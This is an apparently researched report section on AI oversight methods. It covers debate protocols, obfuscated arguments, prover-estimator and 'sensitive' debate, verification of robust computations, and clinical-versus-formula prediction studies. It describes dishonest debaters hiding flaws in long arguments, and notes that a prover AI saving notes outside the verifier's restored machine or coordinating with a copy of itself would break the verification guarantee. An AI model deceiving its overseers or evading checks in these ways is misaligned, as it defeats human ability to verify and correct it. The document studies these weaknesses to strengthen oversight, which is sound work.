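To reuse an idea, someone must first find one worth reusing. Only someone who has thought of the concept "reachable" can write Boolos's short proof, and an expert's most useful concepts may come from years of practice.

Rafael Harth, who has written about factored cognition, holds that intuition is not a separate kind of thinking. In his view, people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, but nearly all the steps of any thought are hidden. Someone who sees 5 × 8 thinks of 40 without observing how. Harth calls such operations *primitives* because they are indivisible to the person using them. A programmer may have a primitive for 2^10 = 1,024, while someone else has to double ten times. A chess professional has primitives that turn arrangements of pieces into estimates of who is winning, and Ramanujan presumably had some very powerful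 ones.

This is a problem for factored cognition because people can't decompose their own primitives. A tree of short tasks must either use the primitives its workers already have or help them acquire new ones. Harth thinks new primitives usually come from talent and long experience, which such a tree can't supply. Choosing experts as workers gives the tree a better starting set, but doesn't let that set grow much.

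Harth's account doesn't by itself imply an exponential amount of work. Ten doublings replace the programmer's primitive, and an overseer who works them out once can reuse the answer. The work multiplies when concepts rest on other concepts and she expands all of them at every use, but it only adds up if she can learn each concept and retain it. If there are 300 layers of one concept each, and each concept takes a day to learn, she needs 300 days, even if full expansion would multiply the length by 2^300. So the objection is serious only for concepts that she can't learn from an explanation, or that she has no good reason to trust once she has learned them.

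Barnes and Christiano raise this second difficulty in *Debate update*. After running debates between people on physics questions, they came to think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident even when they can't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check. An expert's concepts can make an argument much shorter. The expert may trust those concepts because of experience and a sense of how to use them, without being able to derive them from simpler principles. Barnes and Christiano don't measure how common this is, but the description fits a good deal of medicine, engineering and law.

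One reply is that the expert can define the concept for the overseer. This works completely for Boolos's inference. The definition of "reachable" takes one sentence, and everything the proof says about reachable numbers follows from the premises and definitions. It also works for a long series of mathematical concepts, though it may take years. If Lean has checked the proofs, the overseer can skip them and read only the definitions and the statements of the results. She has to read these carefully, as the reviewers of the Lean-checked ETH refutation must, because a correct result doesn't help if it is about something else. Aryal mentions a critique of OpenAI's claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, according to which the informal paper needs an estimate with four extra derivatives but the formal result it cites uses five.

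The reply is weaker when nobody can define the concept well enough. A chess master might explain "the king is unsafe" in terms of missing pawns and open lines, but she will probably judge some positions differently from her written definition, and those may be the ones that matter. She could instead train the overseer on examples until they usually agree. The overseer could then use her own learned evaluation as a leaf judgment, but neither of them would have written down the steps.

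Even a perfect definition may not give her a reason to rely on the concept. One can always define a trained network's concept exactly, as whatever a certain set of weights computes. In mathematics, a proven lemma connects the definition to the conclusion. If a network's concept picks out clauses that tend to end in lawsuits, the connection is a generalisation from past cases, and explaining it more fully would not make it a deduction.

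The overseer can still test the generalisation. If the network makes no mistakes on 300 fresh cases drawn at random, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1%, however complicated the concept is. But she needs cases whose outcomes she can find out, and they must resemble the one she has to judge. The network must also behave the same way when nobody is testing it. If she has to judge an economic policy by its effects over twenty years, she can't collect 300 comparable outcomes before deciding, so she must accept or reject the concept on trust if nobody can justify it in words.

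## Arguments chosen by an opponent, and how many steps must be checked

The fifth premise of the blowup argument is that an overseer can trust an explicit argument only if she sees all of it. In a debate she sees one path through the argument and relies on the debaters to choose a revealing one. Pruning, locality and stored results can reduce the checking, but they help most when whoever wrote the argument wanted it to be easy to check. A lying debater wants it to be hard, and can defend a false answer with an argument that is very hard to check, even if the question has a short honest answer. Hard cases that rarely arise by chance may therefore arise whenever someone benefits from them.

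### What the judge reads and what the debaters must find

Debate takes very little work if we count only the judge's. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debaters' writing combined, to reach the right verdict. Suppose that answering the question takes a million simple logical operations, each combining two earlier values. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts her answer or points to one operation whose result doesn't follow from the two values it combines. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which operation Bob means, since 2^20 is about a million. She then reads three more bits, for the result and the two values, and can see who is right.

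For a computation with s operations, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same method to debates. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken to decide the debate, and Bob points to one. So if a debate of polynomial length can settle a question about n bits of input, a judge can settle it by reading on the order of log n bits. She can't do much better, even by choosing at random what to read. Each bit she reads can send her to either of two places next, so with k bits she can reach at most about 2^k places. If the answer depends on the whole input, she must be able to reach at least n places, so k must be at least about log₂ n.

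For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a bound of around 20 bits, however complex the problem. This is a little optimistic, because the bound depends on how many operations it takes to decide the debate. If it takes n³ operations, the bound is about 63 bits. Both numbers are negligible compared with the million leaf judgments in the depth-6 tree.

The judge saves this much work because Bob searches for the flaw. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find it, and the paper leaves the case of debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. The doubly-efficient protocols described earlier allow for such limits, but their debaters have to write out and examine the whole argument, even if the judge checks only one step. To avoid the blowup altogether, Bob would have to find the flaw without searching the whole tree.

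### The 2020 experiments with human debaters

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested how well people can do this. Their debaters argued about physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One side defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

The judges had to be able to follow an argument without being able to solve the problem themselves. The first judges, hired through an online platform, often paid too little attention or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. To keep the debaters from arguing about wording, they also appointed someone to explain what each problem meant. This person knew about as much physics as the judges and did not see the debate.

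Dishonest debaters at first avoided precise answers, steered away from the weak parts of their case, and made ambiguous statements whose meaning they could choose later. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent this. Each debater had to state explicit claims, and the other side could object to them. The debate then moved on to one disputed claim, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

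The researchers also introduced cross-examination, so that debaters couldn't reinterpret their earlier statements. With an AI debater, one can save a copy when it makes a statement and question that copy later. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point had to explain what the statement meant.

Uncertain claims also needed a rule. Suppose the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim will probably turn out to be true, making the dishonest debater's answer look better. A debater who only wants to win as often as possible should therefore exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes.

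These changes dealt with the problems they were designed for, but dishonest debaters could still often produce obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics problem they studied. In their published examples, nothing in the early branches indicated which half of the tree contained the mistake, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without checking every node.

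The honest arguments were also hard to judge. One had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was expanded. The debaters disagreed very little at its leaves, at most about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf judgment, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

They published examples of these arguments but no win rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments about physics, but not how often such arguments would succeed elsewhere.

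### Why neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. It is too large to factor with known methods, but a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, because some primality tests work without finding factors. An honest debater reports the result of such a test and proves that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if she could reliably tell which one, she could keep narrowing the range and factor the number.

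The dishonest debater can also insist that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong, without knowing which. Expanding the arguments further doesn't help. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. Suppose the dishonest debater divides the numbers up to the square root into a million ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The smaller prime is in exactly one range, so 999,999 of the million claims are true. Even if the judge could check a range, checking 1,000 at random would give her only a one in a thousand chance of finding the false claim.

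In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and the argument fails because of one or a few wrong steps. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, and there are too many to search at random. But a true conclusion may rest on an equally long argument that needs nearly every step to be right, and a dishonest critic can claim that it contains an error somewhere. In both cases, the judge hears one debater defend the argument and the other insist that it has a flaw. Every step she checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step she checks in the dishonest one.

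Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that it is much easier to check a proof about primality tests than to factor a large number. If so, failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there isn't one, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that the number is prime.

The physics arguments showed no such obvious contrast. An experienced physicist may feel that her opponent's approach is messy, but this feeling comes from having solved many similar problems, and she can't easily justify it to a layperson. The judge also can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest expert who spells out her compact concepts may produce a long, fragile one too.

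An argument is *brittle* if one wrong step can overturn it, and *robust* if it survives unless many steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can rely on an argument only if random checking would probably expose a flaw, so the argument must be short or robust. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument, though they didn't try to count these decisions.

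One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness. A decomposition may contain subquestions that the model can't answer, and the overseer can't always detect this without expanding the whole tree.

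### Whether obfuscation is a special case

Some debate researchers suspect that obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances. The liar has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. Factoring makes this easy because knowing that a number has factors is far from finding one. Many other questions have stages in between. For example, if Alice claims to have found the best transit plan, Bob can spend more time on the problem and may find a better one. The overseer can also give each side extra time in turn and see whether the answer changes. In other areas, a lie has to fit with many facts. Someone who invents translations from a language that no one else can read may soon contradict herself.

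The honest debaters of 2020 may also have used the wrong tactics. With more practice, they might have built their cases on several independent lines of evidence, so that a mistake in one would not have mattered much.

Later experiments haven't settled the question. Most of them used language models as both debaters and judges, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes their results as somewhat positive. But these experiments may have been too weak to detect obfuscation, which is a danger mainly in long arguments. A study that compares debate with a baseline needs many questions for a statistically significant result, so each question has to be shallow and require few resources. A better test would use well-trained judges who examine each case closely, and check whether they reach the right answer nearly every time.

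### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation* proposes a form of debate in which Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the last step, a human judges the answer. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size.

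Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into 100 ranges. Bob knows from the primality test that one of the ranges contains a factor, but not which one, so he gives each range a 1% chance. Alice now has to show where he is wrong, and she doesn't know where the factor is either. The range she picks is probably empty, so Bob's estimate for it is off by just one percentage point. If she splits this range into 100 smaller ones and they repeat the exercise, his next estimate is off by at most a hundredth of a point, so Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

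A dishonest Bob could use the same method against a true claim. Suppose Alice's claim holds only if 99 subclaims are all true, and they are. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each of his estimates is off by only about one percentage point, but together they imply that Alice's claim is false.

To rule this out, Alice's argument has to be stable. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. An argument that needs all of its 99 subclaims has ρ = 99, which is why Bob's trick works. But if the conclusion needs only a majority of the subclaims, and two thirds of them are true, ρ is 4. With errors of one percentage point, Bob could then cast at most 4% doubt on the conclusion.

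The scoring relies on this limit. If Bob wrongly rejects a stable claim and his estimates are consistent, he must be at least 1/ρ as wrong about one of its subclaims. The same holds at each level, so his error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ per round. Each round is worth ρ times as many points as the one before, so an honest Alice can win back what she lost at the start by always choosing Bob's worst estimate.

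The paper proves that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can answer every subquestion in it. An honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average score low even if her argument is brittle and neither of them can answer its subquestions. But this guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the debate may still go wrong on a particular one.

The bound on Bob's computation grows as 2^(3q), ignoring smaller factors, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is about a billion for q = 10 and about 10^89 for q = 99. The protocol therefore replaces one exponential blowup with another unless Alice splits each claim into only a few parts. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

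The protocol also doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano posed, which was to distinguish long true arguments from long false ones. In prover-estimator debate, Alice loses with either kind if the argument is brittle. This protects the overseer from accepting falsehoods, but it also keeps the overseer from accepting any true conclusion for which nobody can find a stable argument. The paper defends this trade-off on the grounds that one should distrust any argument that depends on the exact values of many imprecise human judgments.

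How much the overseer loses depends on the subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation* expects ρ to be a small constant in empirical science and legal argument, where conclusions often draw on many uncertain pieces of evidence, but gives no measurements. The claim that a contract contains no dangerous clause is brittle because a single such clause makes it false. Mathematical proofs are usually brittle too, so the paper suggests that debaters could supply them in Lean and debate only the less precise subclaims.

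The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

### A protocol whose cost is ρ^d

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, describes a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, combines these answers. Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses at once if its ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random and the process repeats, until a human judges a single leaf.

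Here ρ is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, the same number as in the stability condition. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total for all the subclaims is ρ. Bob then picks one subclaim at random, each with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

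For example, Alice may claim that a majority of 99 published studies support a statistical assumption, and name 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance (about one in four) of picking one of these. This is the two-thirds case, for which Li and colleagues use the round figure ρ = 4. If Alice names only 50 studies, a single one that does not support the assumption is enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of picking it may be as low as one in 50.

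When the debate continues for d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the debaters have to repeat the debate on the order of ρ^d times. The table gives the numbers for 99 subclaims and depth 3, assuming the same rule and margin apply at every level. Full expansion at that size means judging 99³ = 970,299 leaves.

| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | ρ³ | Debates for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
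|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 2.9 million |
| Majority vote, 50 claimed true | 50 | 125,000 | 374,000 |
| Majority vote, 55 claimed true | 9.2 | 770 | 2,300 |
| Majority vote, 66 claimed true | 4 | 64 | 190 |

If the human judge spends one minute on each debate, the two-thirds case takes about three hours, and the 50-of-99 case takes about three working years. Judging every leaf takes about eight years. When all the subclaims must be true, repeated debates take longer than judging the leaves one by one, because random picks often land on the same leaf twice.

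Most of the improvement comes from the first few extra votes. Raising the number of supporting studies from 50 to 55 reduces ρ³ from 125,000 to 770. One brittle level needn't ruin an otherwise robust argument. If two levels are two-thirds votes and the third requires all 99 subclaims to be true, 4 × 4 × 99 = 1,584 replaces ρ³, and the judge would need about two working weeks for a 95% chance of catching a lie.

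The number of steps to check still grows exponentially with depth. ρ acts as the debate's effective branching factor, which for alpha-beta search of a 99-way tree would be about 10 with perfect ordering. Even with ρ = 4, a debate of depth 10 requires checking about a million steps.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two other respects. Their guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average over many. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's right strategy can depend in complicated ways on Alice's. In Li and colleagues' protocol, he only has to understand the structure of her argument well enough to choose the weights, and he needn't know which of her subclaims are false.

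### Why no similar protocol can do better

Li and colleagues also prove that ρ^d leaf judgments is close to the minimum needed. Suppose Bob is honest and helps the judge, and they can see the entire tree. However they choose which m leaves to examine, some placement of errors among the leaves overturns the conclusion and gives them at most an m/ρ^d chance of noticing. In the two-thirds case at depth 3, they therefore need at least 58 leaf judgments to be right 95% of the time.

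Worst cases do return when an opponent chooses the argument, but in a restricted form. The opponent can put the errors in the worst places, though the damage depends on the argument's ρ and depth. An overseer who rejects sensitive arguments limits how much work a liar can cause, but she can't reduce the work of checking a true conclusion if every available argument for it is sensitive.

This bound is compatible with the earlier result that a judge needs to read only about log n bits. The log n figure covers only the judge's reading and leaves out Bob's work to find the error, whereas Li and colleagues count the human judgments that Bob and the judge need in total to find it.

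The bound also assumes that every leaf has a different question, so the overseer can't reuse answers, and that the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for particular judgments. To learn more than that, they would need some insight into how those judgments come about. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether weaker assumptions about it would allow better protocols. They also ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. If Bob has learned where such arguments usually go wrong, he might find flaws much faster on familiar questions, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

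Like alpha-beta search, the protocol also takes for granted that the leaf judgments are correct.

### Checking robust computations without an honest debater

Debate also requires one debater to be honest, which an overseer who doesn't trust any of her AI systems may not be able to arrange. Guan and colleagues credit Chen, Kalai and Xi with first removing this requirement for a restricted class of computations, in a paper from earlier in 2026. Guan and colleagues then found a more efficient method for the same class.

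Both methods apply to a fixed computation that consults an outside source many times, such as a human judge or a database. The computation is *ε-robust* on a given input if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the source's answers are wrong. A single AI system, the prover, carries out the computation and reports the output. If the output is false, either the prover combined the answers incorrectly or more than a fraction ε of the answers it used were wrong. The overseer can catch wrong answers by checking on the order of 1/ε randomly chosen answers. This ε-robustness is a special case of the robustness that Li and colleagues require, with ρ at most about 1/ε.

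The verifier also has to check that the prover combined the answers correctly, without repeating the whole computation. Guan and colleagues adapt an existing kind of proof in which the prover writes a very long text and the verifier reads a few places in it. The text is too long to send in full, but if the verifier asked for one place after another, a dishonest prover could adjust each reply to the earlier questions. Because the prover is an AI system running on the verifier's own machine, she can save its state, ask one question, and restore that state before asking the next. The prover then has no memory of the other questions, so its answers are no more dangerous than a text it had fixed in advance.

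Guan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained a simple classifier to guess the digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on different six-pixel views of the same image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26).

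The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to the classifier, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size because the median robustness was always between 0.30 and 0.32. If more than 31% of the answers are wrong, each random check has less than a 69% chance of missing them. The chance that 76 checks all miss is then roughly one in two trillion.

The test is less impressive than the comparison between 76 and 67 million suggests. Guan and colleagues selected the first 50 images for which the smallest computation accepted the correct digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the test excluded images on which the vote was close. The prover took about 60 times as long as carrying out the larger computations directly. The verifier saved time only above about seven million views. However, that comparison used stored classifier answers, and the verifier would save time with far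 fewer views if each query took a long time.

A majority vote is also easy to check. With a margin this large, a verifier could ignore the prover, run the classifier on about 150 random views herself, and be just as confident of the result. The method would be more useful for robust computations whose later questions depend on earlier answers, since she couldn't sample those so easily. Guan and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it isn't a realistic test of oversight.

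The method also requires someone to write down the computation before the check begins. For a learned evaluation of a contract, this would mean finding an explicit procedure that gives the same verdict, even when many of the answers are wrong. The protection against cheating depends on erasing everything the prover learned from earlier questions. If an AI system can save notes outside the machine that the verifier restores, or send them to another copy of itself, it can coordinate its answers and the guarantee no longer holds.

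## Expert judgments that have been written out as rules or rubrics

Psychologists have written down procedures for many kinds of expert judgment, and some are very short. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, and found that the formulas did at least as well. This surprised many clinicians, who thought they were responding to a whole pattern that no sum of separate scores could capture. Their belief was a version of the third premise of the blowup argument, that all the parts of a question bear on each other.

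### Clinicians and formulas fitted to their judgments

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested this belief on a task that Meehl had chosen because clinicians considered it "highly configural". Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge 861 psychiatric patients, each clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on a scale from least to most psychotic.

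Goldberg then built a model of each psychologist that multiplies each of the 11 scores by a fixed weight and adds the results. He chose the weights to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the predictions | Correlation with diagnosis |
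|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.46 |
| Three of the scores minus two others | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

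A formula can beat the person it imitates because people are inconsistent. Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here Re is the correlation between the best weighted sum and the diagnoses, and Rs is the correlation between the judge's model and her actual ratings. G measures how well her model agrees with the best weighted sum. C measures any skill outside the weighted sums, by comparing her model's errors in predicting her ratings with the best sum's errors in predicting the diagnoses.

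For the typical psychologist, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08. The first part is therefore about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model of her judgments raises Rs to 1, so the first part rises to 0.31 and the second disappears. The psychologists noticed something that a weighted sum misses, but this added less accuracy than they lost through inconsistency.

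Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removed most of the inconsistency, and modelling the average brought no further improvement. An overseer with enough experts could therefore pool their judgments without writing down a rule, but every expert would have to judge every case.

### Why the exact weights hardly matter

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives evidence that Goldberg's models did not capture the psychologists' reasoning. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan replaced the fitted weights with random ones, fixing in advance only whether each factor counted for or against the outcome. They also put all the factors on a common scale and gave each the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the true outcome in five studies.

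| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
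| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Random weights did about as well as weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better than either. Weighted sums of the same factors tend to agree closely even when their weights differ, as long as each factor counts in the right direction. For example, if X and Y are unrelated factors on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. A formula can therefore match an expert's verdicts fairly well while giving very little evidence of how she reached them.

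The fourth row comes from graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. Faculty members rated 111 students who had spent between one and a half and about five years in the psychology department. Three equally weighted facts from the applications (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) predicted these ratings much better than the admissions committee had. But the committee's figure covers only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale. The committee had also chosen these students partly for the qualities it was rating, so the sample leaves out the weakest applicants, which probably makes the committee's judgment look worse than it was.

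Dawes also describes a case where writing out the parts of a judgment helped to settle a policy dispute. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to adopt a new bullet, and opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought ballistics experts. The psychologists Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. They answered that it should stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each goal. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight to give each goal, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure people. The city council accepted it.

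The choice of weights could only affect which of eight bullets was picked. For every other bullet, some alternative was at least as good in both stopping power and safety and better in one of them, so no sensible weighting would have picked it. The same might happen with the transit designs from earlier in this report, since an overseer can reject a design that costs more and serves riders worse without weighing cost against service.

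### How general the result is

Later reviews found the same pattern in many other fields, though the size of the advantage varies. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared experts and formulas across studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the difference was small or favoured the experts.

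*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) used 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions to compare experts, who combined the evidence by judgment, with formulas that combined it the same way every time. With one possible exception, no formula used information that the experts lacked, and the experts often had more. The formulas' predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with actual performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. For university grades, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48.

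The difference almost disappeared for academic outcomes other than grades, such as faculty evaluations and completing a degree, at 0.47 and 0.46. This comparison included only 161 students judged by experts, and in one sample of 38, the faculty's ratings predicted better than the formula, at 0.74 to 0.54. Under the strictest correction for formulas that fit their original data too closely, the formulas' advantage also disappeared for two of the five kinds of outcome, but experts did no better overall in any of the five.

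The largest set of comparisons between people and models of their own judgments is in Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), which covers 259 tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their models' was 0.64. C, which measures skill that the weighted sums don't capture, averaged only 0.05. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers.

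This average is a limited guide to experts at work, because most of the tasks were laboratory experiments, and where an experimental paper gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. C was 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. It was also higher when the judges had to find the relevant facts themselves (0.13) than when the experimenters listed the facts for them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that these judges used information the researchers left out of the models. Replacing people with models helped less in tasks where judges found their own facts.

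*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) excluded studies that let judges learn from feedback, since people rarely get such feedback in practice. Models still beat judges overall, and there was no clear evidence that expertise changed the result. But judges did better on some individual tasks. For example, ten clinicians who estimated patients' IQs from inkblot tests were more accurate than their models.

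### What a weighted sum leaves out

A sum of separate factors can fit well even when the factors interact. In the ellipse study, the experimenters calculated each value as ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were scores for the ellipse's size, shape and shade of grey, so each feature's effect depends on the other two. Yet a plain sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

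The sum works because raising any one feature raises the value, whatever the other two are. When factors behave this way, adding them up often gives a good approximation even if they interact. The studies therefore can't rule out interactions, which makes them weaker evidence against the third premise. But an overseer who needs only approximately correct verdicts may be able to ignore the interactions.

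Weighted sums fail when a factor can count either for or against the outcome, depending on another factor. Suppose a lease and its guarantee can each define "default" broadly or narrowly, and the client is safe only if the two definitions match. If both definitions are equally common in each document and the choices are unrelated, neither document's definition alone predicts whether the client is safe, and every weighted sum of the two has zero correlation with the right answer. A reviewer who knows the danger can still check for it in one step by comparing the definitions. So a judgment that no weighted sum can match may still be reconstructed with a very short rule of another kind.

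The correlations in these studies also leave room for many individual errors. The best weighted sum in Goldberg's study accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the diagnoses (0.46² ≈ 0.21). A method like this can improve decisions about large numbers of patients or applicants, but it's a poor basis for saying that a particular contract is safe. Some contract lawyers may also be far more accurate than the clinicians were, so replacing their judgment with a rough formula would lose more accuracy.

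A more serious limitation is that somebody has to supply the factors. The psychologists in Goldberg's study received 11 numbers for each patient and only had to combine them. Dawes argues that people are bad at combining information but good at knowing what to look for. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors recorded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

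Only trained doctors could have recorded those features. Each is what this report calls a leaf judgment, and the formula replaces only the doctor's last step of combining them. Similarly, in chess, Dawes notes that grandmasters consider no more moves than weaker experts do, but the way they see the board helps them choose which moves to consider. If perceiving "the king is unsafe" is what Harth calls a primitive for a player, a formula can give that observation a weight without explaining how the player made it. The network that recognised photographs by adding up scores for small patches also left the scoring of each patch unexplained.

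The form in which someone records a factor can also change the result. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the time, compared with 72% for their models, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, 72% of the models beat the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities did best of all by itself, classifying 80% of the companies correctly, though somebody still had to think of using it.

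Goldberg's method is attractive for an overseer because it doesn't need known outcomes. He proposed it for cases such as a suicide prevention centre, where a psychologist must judge callers' risk but rarely learns what happened to them. An overseer could fit a formula to an expert's verdicts on economic policies without waiting twenty years to see their results. The formula would apply the expert's way of judging more consistently than she does, but it would also copy her misconceptions. Pooling several experts' judgments won't remove a false belief they share about what makes a policy work.

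### Rubrics for grading AI systems

A rubric applies much the same idea to the output of an AI system. It lists criteria, each worth a number of points, and a grader decides which ones the output meets. Larger rubrics arrange the criteria in a tree, which makes them decomposition trees that people have written out in full.

*PaperBench* (2025), a test from OpenAI, measures how well AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, an average of about 416 per paper, and the papers' original authors helped check the rubrics. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), which used a smaller version of the test, describes how it is scored. An AI model, o3-mini, decides whether the agent has met each criterion, and the score is a weighted total over the tree of criteria. The smaller version checks only whether the code looks correct,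 without running it, because the full evaluation takes a lot of time and computation.

At one minute per criterion, a person could go through an average PaperBench rubric in about seven hours, compared with eight working years for the depth-6 tree at the start of this report. Writing rubrics for twice as many papers would only double the number of criteria.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers to health questions. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, or about ten criteria per conversation. Answers gain points under some criteria, such as for advising emergency care when the symptoms call for it, and lose points under others for harmful or misleading advice.

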